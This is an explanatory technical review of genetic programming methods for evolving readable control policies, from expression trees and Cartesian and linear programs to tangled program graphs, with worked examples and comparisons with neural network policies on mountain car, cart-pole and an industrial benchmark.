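# Genetic programming for interpretable policies in robotic control and games

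## Policies, black boxes and the genetic programming loop

Genetic programming produces computer programs automatically. A computer creates a population of random programs, scores each one on a task, and builds the next population from altered copies and mixtures of the better ones. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* established the method, and researchers have used it to evolve controllers almost from the start. An evolved controller for a robot or a video game is a short piece of code or an equation that turns sensor readings or screen features into a motor command or a button press.

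Most controllers of this sort are now neural networks that learn by trial and error. Advocates of genetic programming claim that evolved programs are readable and can perform about as well as the networks on many of the same tasks.

### States, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards rather than from examples of correct behaviour. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Often the agent receives only part of the state, called an observation. For example, a single frame of a game does not show how fast the ball is moving. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) distinguishes deterministic policies, which give one action for each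 state, from stochastic policies, which give a probability for each possible action.

In mountain car, a standard toy problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to climb the hill directly, so it has to back up the opposite slope first to gather momentum. The state is the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$, and the action is a push between −1 and 1. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) uses a version in which the reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the top and 0 from then on. One complete policy is $a = v$, which means "push in the direction the car is already moving". It gets the car up the hill, though other policies get there sooner.

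The return adds up the rewards that a policy $\pi$ collects from a starting state $s$:

$$R(s,\pi)=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{k}\,r_{k+1}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps counted, $r_{k+1}$ is the reward that follows step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Hein and colleagues used $T=200$ and $\gamma=0.985$ for mountain car, so the last reward has about a twentieth of the weight of the first. A car that collects fifty rewards of −1 before it reaches the top has a return of about −35. With a hundred such rewards the return is about −52, and a car that never reaches the top gets about −63.

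A policy may do well from one starting position and badly from another, so the score that drives evolution, the fitness, is usually an average over a set $S$ of starting states:

$$F(\pi)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}R(s,\pi)$$

If the three outcomes above came from three starting states, the policy's fitness would be about −50. The original formula also weights each starting state by its probability. Many papers set $\gamma=1$ and report the plain sum of rewards, so "returns" from different papers are not always on the same scale.

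### Black boxes, explanations and readable policies

In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical weights to raise the return. A person who prints every weight still cannot tell from them why the network outputs one action and not another. Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* that a network with two layers of 400 units, a common size in robotic control, performs more than 100,000 multiply-and-add operations for a single decision. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. Neural network policies are black boxes in the first sense, even when they are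 not secret.

One response is to leave the network in control and explain it afterwards with a separate method. Such post-hoc explanations include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, and simple models fitted to the network's decisions. The other response is to put an interpretable policy in control, meaning one whose own form a person can follow from observation to action. Genetic programming mostly takes this second approach, but makes up a small part of the work on it. Of the 54 works on inherently readable policies that Saulières catalogued, four learn equations and three learn programs. Most of the rest learn decision trees, rule lists or hierarchies of sub-policies.

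A readable program fitted to a network's actions can replace the network as an interpretable policy, or serve as a post-hoc explanation while the network stays in control. Any disagreement between the program and the network changes how the robot behaves in the first case and makes the explanation false in the second.

Rudin argues against post-hoc explanations because they cannot be completely faithful to the model they explain. An explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, with no indication of which ones. Matching outputs are also weak evidence that an explanation describes how the model works. In Rudin's example, a model predicts re-offending from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a fairly accurate explanation could cite race even though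 the model never uses it. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows an image classifier whose maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Wilson (2023), in *Evolutionary Methods for Interpretable Control*, applies this objection to control policies and proposes evolution as a way to get policies that need no separate explanation.

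### Does readability cost performance?

The standard objection to readable models is that they perform worse. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (2026) describes this trade-off as fundamental to any predictive technique, although it also cites a study in which more transparent policies matched an ordinary baseline. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling, states that deeper programs make stronger policies possible but that people struggle to understand large ones. Its experiments cap the depth at four. A depth-five program can do anything a depth-four program can, so raising the limit cannot lower the best attainable return, but this does not establish how much the return would rise, if at all.

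Rudin calls the idea of a *necessary* trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. On structured data with meaningful features, simple and complex models usually score about the same. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models and repair the data brought larger gains. There is also a theoretical argument, based on what Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are about equally accurate on given data. If that set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though finding it may be computationally hard.

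The theory does not settle how far this carries over to robots and games, so experiments are needed. Rudin's cases are predictions about people, patients and power cables, where the outcomes are noisy. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) attributes the large set of good models mainly to this noise, which blurs the differences between models. The essay grants that the effect may be weaker in problems without noise, such as recognising objects in images, where enormous networks dominate. Many control benchmarks are closer to these problems, since a physics simulator generally gives the same result for the same action in the same state, and Atari frames are images. But control tasks can also have many good solutions for reasons unrelated to noise, and some of those solutions may be simple. A simulated runner, for example, may be able to hop or gallop for much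 the same return.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) found no general method for deep reinforcement learning that was both readable and high-performing, and the readable programs it discusses did slightly worse than the networks they were meant to explain. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) fitted thousands of small policies to trained networks and found more mixed results. Greater readability did not necessarily lower the return and sometimes raised it, and no single type of policy gave the best trade-off on every task.

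### The evolutionary loop

Descriptions of genetic programming have changed little since Koza's 1992 book. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) still credits it for the basic cycle of random programs, fitness scores, selection and variation. The settings that Hein and colleagues published show what each step involves in practice.

The run begins with a random population of 100 programs for mountain car and 1,000 for harder problems. Each program is a small formula, which the computer stores as a tree, though other formats exist. For example, the tree for $5v + x$ has a plus sign at the root, with $5v$ on one branch and $x$ on the other. The formulas can use the state variables, random constants between −20 and 20, and a short list of functions: arithmetic, comparisons, logical "and" and "or", "if", absolute value, and tanh,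 an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A limit on tree depth keeps the formulas small.

Evaluation comes next and takes nearly all the computing time. The computer runs every program from every starting state and averages the returns. Hein's group did this on a world model, a simulator learned from recorded data, so that bad policies would never run on a real machine. With 100 programs, 1,000 generations, 1,000 starting states and 200 steps per episode, evolving a mountain car policy takes about 20 billion simulated steps.

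The algorithm chooses each parent by holding a tournament, in which it draws three programs at random and keeps the one with the highest fitness. The best program in the population wins every tournament it enters, and a program in the middle of the ranking wins about a quarter of its tournaments. Weak programs therefore have some chance of contributing a useful fragment. Only the order of the scores matters, so an unusually high return gives a program no more offspring than a narrow lead would.

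Crossover takes two tournament winners, cuts a branch from each and swaps the branches. Suppose the parents are $5v + x$ and $\tanh(x - v)$, and the cuts fall at $5v$ and at $x - v$. The offspring are $(x - v) + x$ and $\tanh(5v)$. Both are valid formulas, and either may be much better or much worse than its parents. Mutation changes a single program at random. In general it can replace a whole branch with a random one, but Hein's version keeps the formula's structure fixed and adjusts only the constants, typically by about a tenth of their value (5 might become 5.4). It keeps the altered copy if it beats the original.

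The new population then replaces the old one. In these experiments, 45% of it came from crossover, 5% from unaltered tournament winners, 10% from mutation of constants, and 10% from programs simplified automatically, for instance by merging two added constants into one. The remaining 30% were new random programs. The group chose this high share because smaller populations with fewer random programs often settled too early on mediocre solutions. Other versions, including the one Vacher and colleagues used, copy a few top scorers (the "elites") directly into the next generation so that they are not lost in crossover.

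The cycle repeats until it meets a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of generations. The final program is not guaranteed to be the best possible, and a second run from a different random population will often produce a different program.

The genetic programming loop needs only a score for each finished program, not a derivative. Gradient methods for neural networks work out how a tiny change in each weight would change the output, then move all the weights slightly in a helpful direction. There is no such small step between "plus" and "if", so genetic programming can search over structures that gradients cannot reach directly. For this reason, Wilson classifies it as direct policy search, which sits alongside the more familiar approaches of estimating the value of actions and following a policy gradient.

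A score shows that a program did badly but not which part to change, so the search needs a great many evaluations. The search also does not guarantee an optimal program, so when it returns a poor one, nobody can tell whether good short programs do not exist or the search failed to find one. Rudin raises the same problem about greedy methods for building decision trees. A defeat for genetic programming on some benchmark is therefore weak evidence against readable policies in general.

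### Complexity counts and the Pareto front

To favour readable programs, the algorithm needs a numerical proxy for readability. Hein and colleagues used a weighted count of a formula's parts, with weights from Eureqa, a commercial equation-finding program. Variables, constants, addition, subtraction and multiplication each count 1; division counts 2; logical "and", logical "or", tanh and absolute value each count 4; and "if" counts 5. The formula $5v + x$ has a complexity of 5 because its constant, two variables, multiplication and addition each count 1. Putting it inside a tanh raises the total to 9.

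There are now two things to optimise, and they pull against each other. One option is to merge them into a single score. Rudin does this for classifiers by adding a penalty $\lambda$ for each extra term, so that $\lambda = 0.01$ means giving up 1% of training accuracy to remove one term. The user has to fix that exchange rate in advance. The alternative is to keep every program that no other program beats on both simplicity and return, and to let a person choose at the end. That set is the Pareto front. The returns in this small example are invented, but the counts follow Hein's weights:

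| Program | Complexity | Return | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 1 | −60 | yes |
| $x + v$ | 3 | −52 | yes |
| $x / v$ | 4 | −75 | no, $v$ is simpler and better |
| $5v + x$ | 5 | −43 | yes |
| $5v + x \cdot x$ | 7 | −47 | no, $5v + x$ is simpler and better |
| $\tanh(5v + x)$ | 9 | −42 | yes |

An engineer would probably choose $5v + x$ from this front, because increasing the size from 5 to 9 adds only one point of return.

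The count is a crude measure because it treats $v$ as equally easy to grasp whether it stands for a car's speed or for a valve setting from ten time steps ago. It also covers the whole program, although a person tracing one decision through a chain of "ifs" reads only the branches that apply. Kohler and colleagues discuss this distinction under the term "simulatability". Working out one action of a large decision tree by hand can be easy even when reading the entire policy is hard. They also note that researchers have no agreed definition of interpretability for policies, so any claim about it depends on the measure.

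Hein and colleagues give their mountain car network, which has two hidden layers of ten units, a complexity of 1,581, and their largest network a complexity of 43,617. Those are the sizes the networks would have if rewritten as formula trees, which must repeat a shared intermediate result every time they use it. A mountain car network of that shape has only about 150 weights. The network is still unreadable, but the gap between 5 and 1,581 exaggerates how much bigger it is.

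### What it means to match a black box

Papers in this field often report that evolved programs "match" or are "competitive with" deep reinforcement learning. These phrases can describe quite different findings, which readers can tell apart by asking four questions.

A reported score may describe an average run or the best one, and the two can differ a great deal because both evolution and deep reinforcement learning depend on random numbers. Vacher and colleagues trained Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, five times to get a simulated runner over a jump, and only one run succeeded. A method that succeeds in one run out of five has about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten runs. Reporting the best run is reasonable if the user needs only one working program and the rival method gets the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a median or mean with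 some measure of spread is more informative. Hein's group gives the median and range of ten runs, and Kohler and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results to limit the effect of outliers.

It is hard to establish whether both methods had the same amount of training experience. On two of the obstacles in the same study by Vacher and colleagues, Soft Actor-Critic generally needed more than a million steps to learn. The evolved populations held 1,000 agents, each of which played three episodes of up to 1,000 steps per generation, so a single generation could use three million steps. World models make the comparison harder still. Hein's mountain car programs used billions of simulated steps, but the world model that simulated them was built from only 10,000 recorded transitions of the actual system. Whether that counts as efficient depends on whether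 real data or computing time is scarcer.

**Were the test conditions the same as in training?** A policy can score well by exploiting quirks of the simulator or of a fixed set of starting states. Testing from new starting states is a mild check, and moving from a learned world model to the true dynamics is a stronger one. Altering the task is stronger still, but results depend on the alteration, so a claim that a policy generalises means little unless the paper specifies what changed. Vacher and colleagues found that evolved runners coped with changes in body size they had never trained on. Yet when runners trained on one obstacle were tested on any other, their normalised scores were at most 12% of those of the specialist trained on that obstacle.

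Comparisons between evolved programs and neural networks depend on the strength of the baseline. Rudin asks whether it is fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and conclude that readable models are inaccurate. A comparison can also be unfair to the network, if a carefully tuned evolutionary method is tested against a network with default settings or too little training. A simple baseline matters too. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear policies, which are weighted sums of the sensor readings, solved tasks in MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind many robotic benchmarks. If a weighted sum is enough to solve a task, an evolved program's matching a neural network is mainly evidence that the task was easy.

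## How evolved programs are represented and run

Hein and colleagues stored their mountain car formulas as trees. Other groups evolve lists of register instructions, numbered lists of connected functions, or graphs that link many small programs. The format affects how fast a program runs, how long it looks when written out, and how a single random change can alter it.

A small controller, made up for illustration, shows the differences. It balances a pole that stands on a cart and can tip to the left or right:

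$$a = 2\theta + \dot\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle of the pole, $\dot\theta$ is the speed at which that angle changes, and $a$ is the push on the cart. Positive numbers mean "to the right". Suppose the pole leans right by $\theta = 0.10$ and is moving left at $\dot\theta = -0.05$. The push is $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$. The second term makes the push gentler because the pole is already swinging back.

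### Expression trees

As a tree, the controller has five nodes:

```
      +
     / \
    ×   θ̇
   / \
  2   θ
```

The computer evaluates the tree from the bottom up, multiplying 2 by 0.10 to get 0.20, then adding −0.05 at the root to get 0.15. Software often stores the same tree as the sequence + × 2 θ θ̇, which needs no brackets because + and × each take exactly two inputs.

Koza's usual method for creating the first population produces trees of varied shapes. In half of the random trees, every branch extends to a depth limit, while in the other half branches can stop earlier. The limit itself also varies. To make crossover move larger pieces, Koza's rule cuts at a function node 90% of the time. In the example, three of the five nodes are leaves, so a cut at a random node would usually move just one variable or constant.

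In a tree, each intermediate result can be used in only one place. If a controller needs the square of $2\theta + \dot\theta$, the tree must contain the five-node formula twice under a multiplication node, which makes 11 nodes. Squaring the result again increases the tree to 23 nodes, and ten squarings in total increase it to 6,143.

### Linear genetic programming

A linear program is a list of instructions that runs from top to bottom. It keeps intermediate results in registers, which are numbered storage slots. When the last instruction has run, the value in one agreed register, usually R0, is the output. The pole controller takes two instructions:

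```
R0 ← 2 × θ         (R0 is now 0.20)
R0 ← R0 + θ̇        (R0 is now 0.15)
```

Later instructions can reuse a stored value any number of times. Squaring the output takes one more instruction, R0 ← R0 × R0. After ten squarings, the program has 12 instructions, while the equivalent tree has 6,143 nodes. Sizes measured in instructions are therefore not comparable with sizes measured in tree nodes, even for programs that behave identically.

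Mutation can change an instruction's function, its inputs or the register it writes to, and it can insert, delete or swap whole instructions. Because instructions run in order, swapping the two above makes the program add $\dot\theta$ to R0 and then overwrite the result with $2\theta$. The output becomes 0.20 and no longer depends on the pole's speed.

Evolved programs often contain instructions that cannot affect the output. Researchers call them introns, after the non-coding stretches of DNA. This longer program behaves exactly like the first one:

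```
R1 ← θ × θ̇
R0 ← cos(θ)
R0 ← 2 × θ
R0 ← R0 + θ̇
```

No later instruction reads R1, so the top line is useless. The cosine is useless too, because the third line overwrites R0 before anything reads it. Software can find such lines by going through the program backwards with a list of the registers whose values are still needed. At the end of the program, the list contains only R0. The last line writes to R0, so it stays, and it also reads R0, so R0 remains on the list. The line R0 ← 2 × θ sets R0 without reading any register, so the list is now empty and the software can remove the two lines above it. The computer runs the shortened copy, while the full version stays in the population, where a later mutation may bring an unused line into use.

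The backward pass checks only which registers an instruction reads and writes, so it would keep a line such as R0 ← R0 × 1, which changes nothing. Anyone who wants to understand the program has to simplify such arithmetic separately.

### Cartesian genetic programming

The Cartesian format grew out of a method that Julian Miller and Peter Thomson developed in 1997 for evolving digital circuits. A program is a fixed number of nodes, each applying one function to the outputs of other nodes. The name refers to the original layout, a grid of nodes. Many current versions use a single row.

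*Semantically-Oriented Mutation Operator in Cartesian Genetic Programming for Evolutionary Circuit Design* (2020) describes an encoding in which every node has three genes, two for the sources of its inputs and one for its function. The final genes specify which nodes supply the program's outputs. In the standard version, a node can read only the program's inputs and lower-numbered nodes, which rules out loops.

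For the pole controller, let the numbers 0, 1 and 2 stand for $\theta$, $\dot\theta$ and the constant 2. The three nodes that follow are 3, 4 and 5:

| Item | Genes | Computes | Value | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 3 | 2, 0, × | $2\theta$ | 0.20 | yes |
| Node 4 | 1, 2, × | $2\dot\theta$ | −0.10 | no |
| Node 5 | 3, 1, + | $2\theta + \dot\theta$ | 0.15 | yes |
| Output | 5 | value of node 5 | 0.15 | |

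The complete genome is the sequence 2 0 × 1 2 × 3 1 + 5. To decode it, software such as *CGP++* (2024) works backwards from the output. The output gene leads to node 5, which leads to node 3 and $\dot\theta$. Node 3 leads to the constant 2 and $\theta$. The search never reaches node 4, so node 4 is inactive and the computer does not run it.

Suppose a mutation changes the second gene of node 5 from 1 to 0. This last node then takes $\theta$ as input instead of $\dot\theta$, which doubles the push from 0.15 to $0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30$. The mutation also removes the term that slowed the cart when the pole was swinging back, so the new controller would tend to overshoot. The equivalent mutation would replace one leaf of the tree or one input in the second register instruction. In the original program, changing any of node 4's three genes would leave the output at 0.15.

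*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) used genomes with 40 nodes and four genes per node, all stored as numbers between 0 and 1. The fourth gene is a parameter that scales the node's output. A game with all 18 joystick actions needs 18 output genes, which brings the total to 178. The player takes the action with the highest output. A node can also read a later node's value from the previous time step, which gives the program a simple memory that the standard format lacks.

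The numbering of the nodes gives those near the front of a long genome many more chances of being useful than those near the back. In the example, both later nodes can read node 3, but no node can read node 5. *Analysing the Influence of Reorder Strategies for Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2024) identifies this positional bias as a handicap for the search and compares ways of reordering the nodes.

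### One parent, many offspring and neutral drift

Tree-based genetic programming usually relies on crossover, while Cartesian genetic programming mostly uses mutation alone. Kalkreuth's *A Comprehensive Study on Subgraph Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* describes the role of crossover in Cartesian programs as still an open question two decades after the format appeared.

The usual search, called a (1+λ) algorithm, keeps a single parent. In each generation, the computer makes λ mutated copies of the parent and scores them. An offspring replaces the parent if its fitness is equal or higher. Values of 4 or 5 are common for λ, but Wilson and colleagues used 9 and stopped after 10,000 evaluations, or about 1,100 generations. They gave each offspring new random values for 10% of the node genes and 60% of the output genes.

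Accepting offspring of equal fitness makes the inactive nodes useful. If an offspring had to be strictly better, a change to node 4 could survive only when the same offspring also improved somewhere else. With ties accepted, node 4 can change freely over many generations while the controller's behaviour stays the same. A mutation may later connect it. If the second input of node 5 switches from 1 to 4, the controller becomes $2\theta + 2\dot\theta$, which slows the cart more strongly as the pole swings back. Only one gene has to change, because the multiplication was already there. In a tree, the same step would have to add a multiplication and a constant at once.

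Biologists call such change without consequence neutral drift. Active parts of a program can drift too. For example, if a node returns the larger of its input and −10, and the input never falls below −10, a mutation from −10 to −20 doesn't change the program's behaviour. Turner and Miller (2015), in *Neutral genetic drift*, tested both kinds of drift in Cartesian programs and found that the benefit of drift in inactive genes adds to the benefit of drift in active ones. A review of the format, *Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2020), treats the value of redundant genes as well known, but *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) describes neutral drift as controversial in evolutionary computation generally.

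Neutrality also wastes simulation episodes, because an offspring that differs from its parent only in inactive genes earns the same return. One variant avoids this by mutating each offspring until an active gene changes. In control tasks with random starting states, however, two programs with identical behaviour can receive different scores. A parent that scored well by chance may then keep its place over better offspring unless it is tested again.

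### Tangled program graphs

A tangled program graph divides the work among many small linear programs, which are grouped into teams. Each program outputs a number, called its bid, and has a fixed destination, which is either another team or an action such as "move left". A point where the graph ends in an action is called an action leaf. *Emergent Policy Discovery for Visual Reinforcement Learning through Tangled Program Graphs* (Kelly, Smith and Heywood, 2019) gives a tutorial on the method.

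Every decision starts at one team, the root. The computer runs all the programs in that team on the current observation and follows the highest bid. If that bid leads to another team, the computer runs that team's programs on the same observation, and so on until a winning bid leads to an action.

In a made-up graph for the pole, the root team has two programs. Program A bids $2\theta + \dot\theta$ and leads to the action "push right". Program B bids $-\theta$ and leads to a second team, whose programs lead to "push left" or "do nothing". When $\theta = 0.10$ and $\dot\theta = -0.05$, A bids 0.15 and B bids −0.10. A wins, so the cart moves right and the second team does not run. If the pole leans left and is swinging back, with $\theta = -0.10$ and $\dot\theta = 0.05$, A bids −0.15 and B bids 0.10. B wins, so the second team runs and selects the action.

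The formula for A is the same as the worked controller's, but its output is now a bid, so a value of 0.15 no longer gives the strength of a push. The bids matter only relative to each other, and adding 100 to both would not change the action. To explain why the cart moved right, a person has to read both the winning and losing programs.

Teams can point back to one another, so a decision could loop endlessly. To prevent this, the computer marks each connection it follows. If a marked connection wins again during the same decision, the computer takes the next-highest bid instead. Every team must contain at least one program that leads directly to an action, so a decision can always end in one.

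In the first generation, each graph is a single team whose programs all lead directly to actions. The computer scores every graph, deletes the worst and copies the root teams of the survivors. It then mutates the copies by adding or removing programs, editing their instructions or changing their destinations. When a program's new destination is an existing team, that team becomes part of a larger graph. Desnos, Sourbier and colleagues (2021), who present *GEGELATI*, a software library for this method, point out that the process cannot delete an internal team unless the team becomes a root again. Useful teams can therefore survive for a long time as components of other graphs.

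Cartesian programs rely on neutral changes, but Kelly and colleagues try to avoid them. They compare each new program's bids on the 50 most recent observations with those of the existing programs. If the bids are too similar to those of any other program, they mutate the new program again. Playing a full game takes a lot of computation, and this test avoids playing one with a program that behaves like another already in the population.

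Only part of the graph runs in any one decision. The graph that Kelly and colleagues evolved for the Atari game Kangaroo has 109 teams, but an average decision uses seven of them and executes about 1,200 instructions. The graph for Enduro, a racing game, has seven teams, and an average decision uses two of them and executes 170 instructions. This keeps the amount of computation low, but tracing 1,200 instructions by hand would still take a long time, and understanding the whole Kangaroo policy would mean reading all 109 teams.

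### Several continuous actions

Choosing one winner works for joystick moves, but a robot with six joints needs six motor commands at every step, each of which can take any value in a range. Smith, Heywood and colleagues (2021) extended tangled program graphs to real-valued actions by replacing the action label at the end of the graph with a linear program that outputs the command, although each such program supplies only one of the six numbers the robot needs.

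*MAPLE* (Multi-Action Programs through Linear Evolution; Vacher, 2025) gives each action its own linear program. For the six-jointed runner, a policy consists of six programs that read the same observation, and each computes the torque for one joint. All six outputs are used, so no bidding is needed. This division makes it easy to see which sensor readings affect which joint, but no single program describes how the joints move together to produce a stride.

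MATPG (Multi-Action Tangled Program Graph) puts a decision structure on top of such groups. Teams still choose the path by highest bid. The path ends at a group of programs, which all run and send their outputs to the joints. If the group has no program for a joint, that joint receives a default command.

Evolving the graph and the movements together proved difficult, so Vacher and colleagues used a population of 1,000 separate MAPLE groups and 500 graphs. The groups evolve as complete controllers, and mutation can redirect a connection in a graph to one of them. The graphs combine movements from the groups, such as climbing a wall or ducking through a tunnel.

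This arrangement needs specialists, and selection on average return can easily discard a controller that is excellent on one obstacle and useless on the rest. Vacher and colleagues also tried lexicase selection, which considers one task at a time. To choose each parent, it puts the obstacles in a random order, keeps the programs that score close to the best on the first, then filters those on the second, and so on. A specialist has a good chance of becoming a parent whenever its obstacle comes first. The method works only if the designer can divide the return into separate tasks beforehand.

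The best graph from the five-obstacle course has 36 programs: two teams of three that choose the route, and five groups of six that produce the movements. At most 12 programs run in any step. At the wall, one program in the root team bids highest and leads to one movement group. Another bids highest at both the jump and the stairs, and leads to a second group. At the tunnel and the maze, control passes to the other team. Two programs in that team alternate every two to four steps when the runner is far from the centre of the tunnel, and a third takes over near the centre. The published analysis covers the six programs that choose the route. It explains which movement the runner uses at each obstacle, but the 30 programs that produce the movements would need a separate analysis.

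### Constants and functions

Evolved programs need a source of constants, such as the 2 in the pole controller. Tree-based systems traditionally draw random constants when they create a branch, and arithmetic can combine these into new values. Hein and colleagues also adjusted constants by mutation. Wilson and colleagues let the fourth gene of each node evolve like any other and scaled it to lie between −1 and 1. Vacher and colleagues multiplied each instruction's result by its own constant, which they mutated using a rule from AutoML-Zero, an earlier system that evolved machine learning algorithms. Two neighbouring programs in their best graph contain the same constant, 0.727467, which suggests that the programs share an ancestor.

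A program with a good structure can score badly because one of its constants is wrong. If the pole controller had −2 instead of 2, it would move the cart away from the lean and the pole would fall at once. Its fitness would be no better than a nonsensical program's, and selection could remove it before a mutation corrected the number. An optimiser could tune the constants of every new structure before scoring it, but that would require many more simulated episodes per structure.

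The function set is the list of operations that a program may contain, and it limits what evolution can find. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and constants can produce only polynomials, which change smoothly. No polynomial can represent a controller that applies full force to the right whenever $2\theta + \dot\theta$ is positive and full force to the left otherwise, where $\theta$ is a pole's angle and $\dot\theta$ is its angular velocity. Adding "if" makes this controller possible. The inputs also limit what evolution can find, because a program without memory cannot compute the pole's velocity from its current angle alone.

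A function with a familiar name can perform an unusual operation. In the set used by Wilson and colleagues, addition returns $(x+y)/2$, and the software limits all results to between −1 and 1. Halving every score makes no difference when the program selects the joystick move with the highest score, but it would matter if the output were a motor command.

Since crossover and mutation can connect almost any parts, every function must cope with every possible input. The usual remedy for division by zero is a "protected" division that returns a fixed value, often 1. Such conventions are part of the program even though they do not appear in the formula. One of the team programs that Vacher and colleagues print, with its constants rounded here, is

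$$p_2 = -0.064\,\log\bigl(-0.416\,\sin(-0.856\,s_6)\bigr)$$

where $s_6$ is the angle of the runner's front shin. When that angle is slightly negative, the program takes the logarithm of a negative number, which has no ordinary value. The formula alone does not tell a reader what the bid will be.

A larger function set makes more policies possible but enlarges the space of programs to search. The first tangled program graphs used only eight instructions: the four arithmetic operations, cosine, logarithm, exponential, and one that reverses a number's sign if it is smaller than another. Desnos and colleagues built their library so that users can substitute their own instructions. The runner's set also contains tangent and modulo, and one of its team programs is roughly $\tan(-0.75(s_{17} + s_6))$, where $s_{17}$ is a number identifying the type of obstacle and $s_6$ is a shin angle. Their sum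 has no physical meaning, but the tangent happens to be high for some obstacle types and low for others, so the formula works as a switch.

### Program growth and its control

Programs often grow longer over a run without achieving a higher return. Researchers call this bloat, and it is a problem for a method used because its programs are readable. Bloat has several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same run.

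Crossover gives padded programs an advantage. Suppose a copy of the pole controller also contains the term $0 \times B$, where $B$ is a branch of 13 nodes. The tree now has 21 nodes but still outputs 0.15. Most changes to a good controller make it worse, but a cut anywhere in $B$ does no harm. If crossover is equally likely to cut at any node, 13 of 21 cuts, or 62%, are harmless. The original five-node controller has no such branch, so more of the padded program's offspring keep their parent's return.

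Programs can also grow without this kind of protection. For any given behaviour, there are far more long programs than short ones, because there are endless ways to add code that cancels out. Once the search stops finding improvements, random variation among programs with equal returns therefore tends to produce longer ones.

The simplest way to restrain program size is a hard limit, such as a maximum tree depth or number of instructions. A Cartesian genome has such a limit built in, since a genome with 40 nodes can't encode a program that uses more than 40. Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024), in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, evolved linear and Cartesian programs on eight simulated robot tasks and found that the graphs tended to stay small even when they were competitive with deep reinforcement learning. A limit has to be loose enough to allow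 good controllers without leaving too much room for padding.

In tangled program graphs, simpler parents stay in the population alongside their larger offspring. The algorithm deletes only the lowest-ranked graphs, so an offspring that merely equals a good parent also survives, and a graph can grow without improving. Kelly and colleagues' argument that a more complex graph must perform better than its parent to survive is therefore somewhat too strong.

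Another option is to make small size an objective alongside return, either through a penalty or by selecting for the Pareto front. *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* applies genetic programming to symbolic controllers and reports solutions orders of magnitude lighter than neural networks. However, because no program is shorter than a single variable, the best one-variable controller is always on the front, even if it performs poorly. In early generations, before any longer program performs well, such tiny programs can take over the population and leave little material for building better ones.

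Gentler versions compare sizes only when two programs have nearly the same return, or ignore size until the algorithm has found a good controller and then continue the run with size as a second objective. In the padded pole controller, the second approach would favor any offspring that lost the $0 \times B$ term and still balanced the pole.

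## Experiments comparing direct search with imitation of a neural network

Genetic programming can produce a readable policy in two ways. Direct search, the method described so far, selects programs by their return. Imitation starts with a neural network that already does the task well, records its actions in many states, and evolves a program to match them. Imitation looks easier because scoring a program against recorded actions takes no simulated episodes. Each record also gives the search separate information, while a return is a single number for a whole episode.

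Hein and colleagues compared direct search with imitation of a neural network on three tasks, and direct search did better on all three. The difference was slight on mountain car and very large on a simulated industrial plant. However, they used a basic form of imitation, and researchers working with decision trees have had much better results from a more careful version.

### Three tasks with shared world models

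For each task, Hein's group began with a batch of recorded transitions. Random actions produced the batches for mountain car and cart-pole. The group built a world model from each batch and trained a neural network policy on that model. Direct search evolved equations, scoring each by its return on the same world model. For imitation, the network policy controlled the world model for many episodes, and genetic programming searched for equations that reproduced its actions with the smallest error. The group ran each method ten times per task, then tested all the policies from new starting states on the original simulator, which they call the real dynamics.

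Imitation had a larger search budget than direct search, with populations ten times as large. On cart-pole, direct search used about 100 billion simulated steps, while imitation could compare up to 700 billion formula outputs with the network's actions. Imitation's poor results are therefore unlikely to be due to testing too few candidate formulas.

In the cart-pole task, the policy pushes a cart left or right 40 times a second to keep a pole upright and bring the cart to the centre of its track. The reward is 0 when the pole and cart are close to their targets, −1 once either has left its permitted range, and −0.1 otherwise.

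The industrial benchmark reproduces difficulties typical of industrial equipment such as gas turbines, but does not model any particular machine. The policy adjusts three controls, called velocity, gain and shift, to keep fuel consumption and wear low under a load it cannot influence. The effects of these adjustments are noisy and delayed, and the current readings show only part of the system's state. The world model therefore takes as input the last 30 readings of each of six variables, 180 numbers in total.

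Hein and colleagues report penalties, which are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Task | Network on the world model | Direct search on the world model | Results on the real dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 41.0 | median 41.8 from complexity 5 | direct search slightly better than imitation |
| Cart-pole | 27.1 | median 27.5 or lower from complexity 13 | direct search better than imitation at almost every complexity, and better than the network from complexity 11 |
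| Industrial benchmark | 165.5 | median worse than the network, best run slightly better | direct search better than the network from complexity 11; imitation fails badly |

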